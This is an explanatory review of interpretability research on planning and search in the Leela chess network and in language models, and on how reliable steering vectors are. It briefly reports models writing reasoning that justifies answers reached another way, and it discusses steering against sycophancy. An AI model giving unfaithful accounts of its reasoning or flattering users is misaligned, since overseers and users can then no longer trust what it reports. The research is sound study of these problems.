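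If Leela uses the third move to choose the first, something must carry information between their squares. Patching head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than patching any of the network's other 359 attention heads. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

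Other heads seem to help work out what the third move would achieve. The attention patterns of 78 heads resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the puzzle above, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked the information they carried from that move's target square, but still let the network represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect. This is some of the best evidence that the network works out the consequences of future moves, because the blocked information comes from a square the piece has not yet reached.

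Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's target from the first move's target. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. This is weaker evidence than the interventions. The random network is an easy baseline to beat, and because the dataset contains only puzzles that Leela solves, we shouldn't expect 92 per cent in ordinary positions.

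### How much depends on sacrifices

The filtering also increased the share of puzzles in which the first two moves had the same target square, from 47 to 83 per cent. The squares often match because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The smaller network is probably especially weak at sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it could solve raised the proportion with sacrifices.

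The effects are generally much weaker when the two targets differ. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 has a smaller effect than zeroing all the head's other weights. The averages for the whole dataset therefore mostly describe how Leela handles sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they chose positions where look-ahead was likely.

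Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted chess puzzles by the squares their moves land on. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another, typically as a sacrifice, a capture and a follow-up elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. The head in layer 12 was the most important for 112 puzzles, but no single head stood out for 123 puzzles. Leela may spread look-ahead over many components in those positions, or rely on it less.

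### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz used the same sorting to study moves further ahead. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent's replies land on the squares of the player's first two moves. It had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The third move showed a similar contrast. This suggests that Leela has a general mechanism for "move, capture, move elsewhere" that works at more than one point in a sequence, rather than a separate rule for each depth.

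The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe found the move only slightly more often in Leela than in a random network. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The count includes both sides' moves, four by the player and three by the opponent.

He also tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line of play. He needed puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent each, and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation of each line. Only about 600 of the four million puzzles on Lichess met all his conditions. As expected, disrupting the target of one first move made Leela more likely to choose the other. Disrupting the target of the third move in one line often had the same effect. Leela therefore seems to represent later moves from both lines,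 and these representations affect which first move it plays.

### Does Leela compare the lines?

Representing two lines of play is look-ahead, but a search would also have to compare them. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network makes this comparison, and Cruz acknowledges that he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

His results would also appear if Leela scored each first move separately. If moves A and B both have a score of 2 and the network ignores all other moves, each has a probability of 50 per cent. If a patch then lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73 per cent, although A's score hasn't changed. Here the network compares the moves only when it turns their scores into probabilities, a step that image classifiers also perform. It would be more informative to check whether disrupting one line changes the other move's score before that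 step.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found signs that a newer Leela network scores candidate moves separately. They broke its attention and MLP blocks into sparse features, then identified the 100 features that most affected each of the two moves the network rated highest. On average, the two lists shared roughly 13 features, or 7.05 per cent of all the features on either list. When the network rated one move far above the other, the overlap fell to 1.63 per cent. In those positions, removing an earlier feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

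This looks more like parallel evaluation than a procedure that works through lines and compares them. Parallel evaluation could count as search in the broad sense if each score reflected the consequences of its move, and the experiments with the rook, bishop and knight heads suggest that some scores do. But none of this work has identified a value that Leela assigns to a whole line, or a step that discards one line because another ends better. The evidence for search is therefore weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers can follow a route as it grows, hits a wall and is dropped in favor of another.

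The network also does not reliably carry out even the simplest search. In one position that Lin and colleagues analysed, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would have found the win.

The network represented much of what makes the mate work, such as the bishop's control of h7. But Lin and colleagues found that a white pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with the mate, lowered the probability the network gave the winning move. When they removed the feature marking that pawn, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. They think the pawn led the network to give too much weight to defence. This is only one position, but the same sort of failure is common in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues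 studied.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to read a choice of move from every layer of the network. Their version keeps the steps in later layers that rescale the activations.

The moves read from later layers were generally better. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 614 after layer 0 to 1,121 after layer 11, then to 2,264 for the full network of 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14). But the ranking of individual moves did not improve smoothly. It had little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, and some correct solutions appeared in one layer and disappeared in later ones.

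In a later revision of the paper, Sandmann and colleagues examine 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the full network plays a different one. Some of these intermediate answers could be correct by luck, since any of the network's many layers could happen to pick the right move. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles.

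The main results held up. Activations at the third move's target square still had an unusually large effect on the correct move's probability. Zeroing the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of puzzles, this had a larger effect than zeroing all the head's other weights together. A probe recovered the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved.

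They also tested the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first. Zeroing the same weight displaced that move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them. So look-ahead helped produce the right answer in many of these positions, though other components could often keep the move in first place without that weight. Most of the switch away from the correct move then happened in the last layer's MLP block.

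### A shift towards safe moves

The moves that replaced the solutions tended to be safe ones. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten measures of properties such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a property on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the property. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 40. If a layer gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the average change is 12 − 16 = −4. If a later layer shifts to 90 and 10 per cent, the average becomes 18 − 4 = 14.

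Leela's early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift caused the failures, the researchers used gradients to find directions in the activations that change these preferences. They calculated the directions from ordinary game positions, not puzzles. The best intervention, applied at layer 13, just before the last layer, reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats. This raised the share of general puzzles Leela solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less.

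In the general set, the intervention also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the 71.7 per cent figure doesn't mean that it uncovered a hidden answer each time. A push towards riskier moves will often help in puzzles, because the winning move is frequently a sacrifice. With that push, Leela solved 519 general puzzles that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show how the last layer implements that preference.

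The last layer more likely rejects these solutions because it applies a preference that usually works in ordinary games than because training taught Leela to reject these particular moves. Leela's training target was the result of a search, not the answer to a puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. When the researchers combined the network with a tree search, the last layer increased the search needed to solve forgotten puzzles but helped with the puzzles that the network already solved alone.

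They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but traced the causes in only one. In many of these puzzles, Leela's activations encode the later move, and changing those activations affects the probability of the right first move, so Leela does look ahead. But that doesn't mean it will play the move that its look-ahead supports. A researcher who had correctly identified the look-ahead mechanism, but not the preference for safety in the last layers, would wrongly predict that Leela plays the right move. Someone who saw only the wrong move might mistakenly conclude that Leela had failed to look ahead.

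## Planning ahead in language models

Leela chooses one move and then evaluates a new position. A language model has more ways to plan because it reads what it has already written. It can search in its written reasoning, where anyone can read it, by writing down a possible answer, finding a fault in it and trying another. It can also carry a plan in its activations while it writes, because attention gives later positions access to what earlier ones computed. Or it could compare alternatives within the single pass that produces one token, as researchers hoped to find in Leela.

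Written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The models must have been using the suggested answers before they wrote the justifications. To learn what a model had settled on in advance, we have to look at its activations.

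### The couplet test

Most of this work uses rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have selected "rabbit" first and then written a line that leads to it. It may instead have written "His hunger was like a starving" with no ending selected, then picked a word that made sense and rhymed. Both processes would produce the same couplet.

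Couplets are a good test of planning because we know roughly where the rhyme will come and how it should sound, although the words just before it don't determine it. Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents something about a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require causal evidence that a representation of a future word both leads the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it. Predicting future tokens with a probe isn't enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many of its future tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them. Causal evidence for forward planning alone isn't enough either. In "The capital of Texas is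 Austin", removing an "Austin" representation at the word "Texas" might stop the model from writing "Austin" later, but the model would probably still write "is", which would mean the representation didn't shape the text leading up to "Austin".

### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported causal evidence for both parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns sparse features to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

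When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, since "like a starving" would not have suited "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it didn't rhyme. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that adding a chosen word succeeded 70 per cent of the time across 25 poems. In the example where the researchers tried every position, the intervention worked only at the newline.

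This is strong evidence of planning in those poems, but it is less clear how often the model plans. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may have chosen the words without planning. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

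### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used a much simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To switch a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines that rhyme with each word, then subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single token of a new first line. If the second line then rhymed with "pain", the model had used information from that token to choose its rhyme.

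To test for backward planning, the researchers took a second line, removed its last word, and asked the model to fill the gap without seeing the first line. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model had prepared for an "-ick" rhyme while writing the line, it should often fill the gap with an "-ick" word. All the models recovered the rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the line towards a new rhyme, the models usually recovered the new rhyme about as often as they recovered the original from unsteered lines.

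Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most produced the new rhyme nearly as often as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in two of Google's open models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The steering position greatly affects what the result means. Steering at the last word usually worked best in the lower layers, where it may simply make the model process that word as a different one. The model could then write most of the second line before using the altered word to choose a rhyme, and the steering would count as successful even if no plan existed when the line began. The backward test is better evidence of planning because it shows that the rhyme influenced at least some of the earlier words.

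That influence often comes late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads attend to the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they affect the output mainly at a few positions near the end. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model favoured "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it. Copying only those two heads' outputs from the steered run reproduced 89 per cent of the change. Across four examples, the figure ranged from 59 to 93 per cent.

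The models also seem to plan a sound more reliably than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make the line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they changed the word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

### Where the rhyme is readable and where it matters

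*Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) compared what probes could decode at each position with what patching could change there, in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the newline predicted the rhyming word much better, although it was about as far away. In the largest model of each family, they also clearly beat probes at the first word of the second line.

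The patching experiment copied activations from a run on a first line ending in, say, "fear" into a run on the same line ending in "fright". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
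| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore contain readable information about the rhyme at the newline but hardly use it there. A newline that attends strongly to "fright" will pick up information about how the word sounds, whether or not anything later uses it. Size alone doesn't explain why these models differ from Gemma-3-27B, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma.

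In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to change it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to carry most of the information from the last word to the newline, though none had a measurable effect alone. When the researchers patched only the path through all five heads, 57 per cent of the lines switched rhyme, close to the 63 per cent from replacing the newline's entire activation at the best layer. These figures come from five pairs of first lines, and the success rate of replacing the activation at that layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs.

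Both studies found that the last word matters in nearly every model and that the newline matters in Gemma-3-27B but not in the Qwen or Llama models. They differ mainly in what they count as planning. *What's the Plan?* describes planning as universal, while *Where's the Plan?* looks for a position where a plan forms and drives the output, and finds one only in Gemma-3-27B, at the newline. *Where's the Plan?* did not test Gemma2 9B, so that model isn't a counterexample to its results.

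Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend entirely on the newline. When Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the newline, the model still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well. It also performed adequately when they blocked only the last word, and did badly only when they blocked both. The newline can redirect the rhyme, but the model also has a copy of the rhyme information at the last word.

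Jacopin's attempt to reproduce the Claude result shows that a choice made at the last moment can easily look like a plan. In Gemma 2 2B, he suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected "around" at each position of a nearly finished couplet. The probability of "around" jumped to 46 per cent when he intervened at the final token and stayed close to zero when he intervened anywhere else. Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar spike. The final token comes immediately before the rhyme, so there were no words left to plan, but in the first version of the paper Jacopin treated the spike as a replication of the planning site in Claude. In a July 2026 correction, he acknowledged that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in either model.

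### How far back a plan reaches

Hanna and Ameisen first tested planning over a shorter interval. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an" before the profession. Among Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it was correct for the next word.

In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect on "a", the more common article. The researchers tested whether the "accountant" features just push directly towards "an", in the way that one common word predicts another, by holding all the other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so the planned word influences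 the article largely through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" would be a poor example of planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that Qwen-3 does something similar when completing "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where it has to choose "is" before writing "1". Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

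Maar and colleagues found an effect on "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models, even the smallest. Their prompts began with two example answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which may have made the choice easier. Like Hanna and Ameisen, they also tried sentences with "is" and "are". Steering Gemma3 27B changed the verb fairly often in one direction, but it changed the number itself in only 9 per cent of cases in one direction and never in the other.

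Hanna and Ameisen found little planning at the start of a couplet's second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sounds it needed to rhyme with. Changing the features for those sounds at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent.

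The words in between changed too, but they didn't seem to prepare for the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then asked the model to complete each while still steering it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines. This is evidence against backward planning, although the test may be too strict, because steering that is strong enough to produce the rhyme after either line can hide a modest difference in how well the lines prepare for it.

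This also helps explain why Maar and colleagues' backward tests gave more positive results. Those tests measure only whether a line leads to the right sound more often than chance, and the last two or three words could be enough to produce that effect. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features that promote a particular word slightly in advance, such as "night" before "in the night". When they activated features like these in short stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. The open models therefore seem to plan short phrases more often than whole lines.

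Ordinary training may not reward longer plans much. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from the correct word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its mistakes.

### Arithmetic by many heuristics

A model can also answer without planning or search, even when the answer seems to need working out. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, one neuron is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same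 for numbers from 120 to 160. Each neuron raises the scores of many numbers, but only 158 gets a higher score from all three.

The real model combines many more such rules. When the researchers kept 200 neurons in each of its middle and later layers and replaced the rest with their average activations, the model could still do the arithmetic. For each of the four operations, they matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a simple heuristic. The matches are approximate, because a neuron counted if its activity overlapped enough with the pattern expected from the heuristic.

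*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) recounts later work showing that removing these heuristic neurons badly damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. This is half of the evidence we would want for a functional module, even though the module is a collection of separate rules.

Researchers still disagree about whether "a bag of heuristics" is the right description. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts it with the proposal that some models use a "Clock" algorithm, which represents numbers partly as angles and adds them by rotation. For example, if each unit is 36 degrees, 6 and 9 become 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees stands for 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

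These accounts may overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found one group of features that put 36 + 59 near 92 and another that determined the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. Rotation could supply the last digit in a system that otherwise uses rough ranges. There may also be no single method, because *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition can learn different strategies depending on the optimizer.

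None of these methods needs search, any more than an image classifier does when it scores its labels.

### Why search in one pass is hard to learn

Path-finding seems more likely to require search, but small transformers have trouble learning it. Saparov and colleagues found that the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and that adding parameters did not solve the problem.

The later star-graph results of Xu and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is discovering a method during training, not representing it. Their models also handled much longer problems when they wrote out their steps, so a model that searches well in writing may not do the same search while computing a single token.

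### Is a planned word the result of a search?

The evidence supports the claim that Claude chooses a word in advance, but not that it searches over possible lines. Two candidate words were active at the newline, and suppressing "rabbit" allowed "habit" to take its place. This looks a little like choosing between routes in Sokoban, but the Sokoban network weakens a route that runs into a wall, whereas nobody has shown that Claude works out how a line ending in each word would read and chooses the better one. When an intervention introduced "green", Claude wrote towards it even though it didn't rhyme. Claude might have compared candidates before the intervention, but nothing afterwards reliably rejected a bad choice.

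The model may merely be predicting how its own line will end. It would be natural for it to learn this, because a likely ending helps it predict the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning features seem to represent the word in general, not specifically as a planned word, so the features alone don't distinguish a prediction from a goal.

A forecast and a goal differ in how the model uses the representation. In Claude, replacing "rabbit" with "green" often makes the model write a line that leads to "green". A forecast alone wouldn't have that effect, so the word works as a temporary stored goal, even if the model arrived at it by predicting text. That description is too strong for most of the open models, which keep the sound of the first line available and use it when they need a rhyme, sometimes a few words early.

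## Steering vectors and what they show about internal structure

Maar and colleagues switched a couplet's rhyme from "sick" to "pain" by adding a steering vector, the difference between two average activations, at one token. Researchers also build steering vectors for broader behaviours, such as agreeing with the user or refusing requests. Successful steering suggests that the network represents the behaviour as a direction and uses that direction to produce it, but does not prove it.

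The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts. One text in each pair shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are a chosen layer's activations for pair i, the steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

To compute a steering vector v for a behaviour, a researcher can take the mean activation at one layer on examples showing the behaviour and subtract the mean on examples without it. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv. A larger positive α pushes the activation further towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away.

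*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses impatience as an example. In one pair of texts, the model reads a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, followed by the letter of one answer. The two texts differ only in that letter. Averaging over hundreds of such questions should cancel what is particular to each question and leave what the impatient answers have in common.

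### When the examples agree on a direction

Braun built steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. He used 250 pairs to build each vector and tested it on 500 new questions. He measured success by how much steering raised the logit of the answer showing the behaviour relative to that of the other answer.

The vectors worked on average but moved about a third of the answers the wrong way. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent for individual behaviours. More examples would probably not have helped much, since 150 pairs gave almost the same direction as 500 for most behaviours. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training texts didn't clearly help either.

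A better explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to one consistent direction. Suppose three pairs give the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0). The cosine of the angle between each difference and the average measures how closely the two align. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here the cosines are 1, 0.89 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.93.

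Now suppose the differences are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). Their average is (0.33, 1), and its cosines with the three differences are 0.32, 0.95 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.57. The formula still produces a steering vector, but only the second difference points in nearly the same direction as that vector. For the first pair, the vector would mostly push the activation in a direction unrelated to the pair's difference.

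Across the 36 behaviours, higher directional agreement went with larger effects and fewer answers moving the wrong way. Braun added each vector at its full length, and the more steerable behaviours tended to have larger activation differences, so some of the larger effects may come from longer vectors. Vector length doesn't explain why fewer answers moved the wrong way, because lengthening a vector should not improve its direction.

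Braun also measured how well the two groups of examples separate along v. His measure, d′, is the distance between the group means divided by the groups' typical spread. If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. A higher d′ also predicted more reliable steering.

For behaviours that were hard to steer, other linear methods found directions along which the groups hardly overlapped. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours cleanly and that averaging finds the wrong direction, because Braun fitted the directions to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each and measured separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random.

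### Two studies with opposite results

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, writing in capitals, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. The model wrote free text, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. This score had practically no correlation (−0.045) with the separation of the examples.

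Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong relationship in six models from three families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

Here |v|² is the squared length of the steering vector, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activations within each group. The signal-to-noise ratio's correlation with steering success ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models. Directional agreement did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. The ratio's correlation with success was still 0.74 after average differences between datasets were removed, so it could help a researcher choose a layer as well as a behaviour.

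| Experiment | What the researchers measured in the examples | How they measured success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 behaviours, free text | Separation, without dividing by spread | Judge's average score for the behaviour | No correlation |
| 36 behaviours, multiple choice | Directional agreement, and separation divided by spread along v | Change in preference between two answers | Both predict success |
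| 38 datasets, multiple choice | Directional agreement, and squared separation divided by total variance | Change in preference per unit of α | Both predict success |

One difference is that Bas and Novak did not divide by the spread. Two groups whose means differ by 4 are easy to tell apart if each has a standard deviation of 1 but not if each has one of 8. Bas and Novak's raw measure would be the same in both cases. It is also unclear exactly what they measured, because they describe the separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in the judge's scores for the training texts in another.

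The measures of success differ even more, because a stronger push towards the right answer counts as a better result in a multiple-choice test but can ruin an answer in free text. Bas and Novak found that the behaviour became stronger as α rose to a moderate value and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent and relevant. If the vectors kept their original lengths, one with a large separation would reach this breakdown at a lower α, so the separation that helped in multiple choice could hurt in free text.

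The judge's score also measures how much of the behaviour the model showed after steering, not how much steering added. A model that was already agreeable could score highly with a useless vector. Nobody has scored the same vectors on the same behaviours both ways, so we can't tell which of these differences matters most. The multiple-choice results are more consistent, but they don't show that a vector will work in ordinary writing. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't test whether steering damaged the text.

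The paper tests why its measures work, using artificial activations built from one known behaviour direction and a random selection of other features. Both the signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement correlated strongly with how well the steering vector v recovered the known direction (rank correlations of about 0.9), and much less with how many other features were active. Steering may therefore succeed when averaging finds the right direction. But the artificial data always contained a single right direction, and a real behaviour may have several or none.

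### How much of the effect belongs to the direction?

Even a reliable steering vector might change a model's behaviour only because it disturbs the model, as a push in almost any direction would. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering vector with 960 alternatives to find out how much this matters.

The vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts. To compare it with random vectors, the researchers scaled every vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, a KL divergence of roughly 0.1. Giving the vectors the same length would have made the comparison unfair, because some directions disrupt a model much more than others.

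At that strength, the steering vector raised the score for less sycophantic answers by 4.23. The 320 random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, 26.5 per cent as much, and none matched the steering vector's effect. Each random direction was as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so an effect that reversed with the direction would average out to zero. The 1.12 must therefore come from the disturbance itself, perhaps because the model's tendency to agree is easy to disrupt.

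The other 640 alternatives were more closely related to the training examples. Half were random directions within the eight dimensions where the activations varied most. For the rest, the researchers took the differences between paired examples, flipped the signs of a random selection, and averaged them all. The table groups all 960 alternatives by their cosine similarity to the real steering vector.

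| Average cosine with the steering vector | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect depends strongly on direction, and reversing the steering vector changed the score by −3.90. We therefore can't simply subtract the random directions' share and attribute the remaining 73.5 per cent to the label "less sycophantic". If every push included a fixed gain of 1.12, the steering vector's direction would contribute 3.11, and reversing it would change the score by −3.11 + 1.12, or about −2. The actual drop was almost twice as large, so disturbance contributes little along this direction.

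Directions other than the steering vector also work. Some that pointed about 73 degrees away from it (a cosine of about 0.30) produced nearly three-quarters of its effect. They weren't arbitrary, since almost all the completely random directions had cosines close to zero. Directions built from the same activations may include other features that affect sycophancy, and the researchers could push harder along those that disturbed unrelated text less. Braun also found that vectors built for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt worked about equally well, although they pointed in different directions.

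Luo and colleagues' test with reversed differences shows how hard it is to design a fair comparison. Reversing differences at random is meant to remove the connection with the behaviour, but when the differences agree, it often produces the original direction again. With the earlier differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), four of the eight possible choices of sign give an average whose cosine with the original vector is at least 0.7. The other four give the opposite directions.

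In the real experiment, a quarter of these 320 vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector. Four had a larger effect than the steering vector, so it failed the statistical test that the researchers had set in advance. The failure is weak evidence against the steering vector because all four were close copies of it, with cosines above 0.8.

Luo and colleagues worked out the relationship between cosine and effect after seeing the results, and they measured it for only one behaviour in one layer of one model, so applying the percentages elsewhere would be risky.

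They also checked whether steering of this kind makes a model more truthful or just more contrary. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and scored two models in two ways. In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, so it would have looked successful every time if they had tested only those prompts. But in three of the cases, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like opposing the user than correcting errors.

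Human ratings of the models' written answers differed from the scores. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, without harming its answers when the user was right. Qwen3-14B, which had produced the one good result in the scores, hardly improved. Labeling a vector "truthfulness" therefore requires support from more than one kind of test, even when the vector clearly changes the output.

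### Days of the week and the shape of the path

Steering along a straight line relies on every point on that line being a sensible activation. *Manifold steering* instead follows the shape of the activations that the model normally produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this method on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

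For each day of the week, researchers averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 28 when that day was the correct answer. The seven averages formed a rough circle in calendar order, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. To steer from Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation either straight from one average to the other or along the curve past Tuesday and Wednesday.

If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 of a radius from the centre, far from every day, while the midpoint of the curved path is on the circle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

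Steering along the curve shifted probability from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. In an example from Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, some of the tokens the model predicted along the straight line weren't days.

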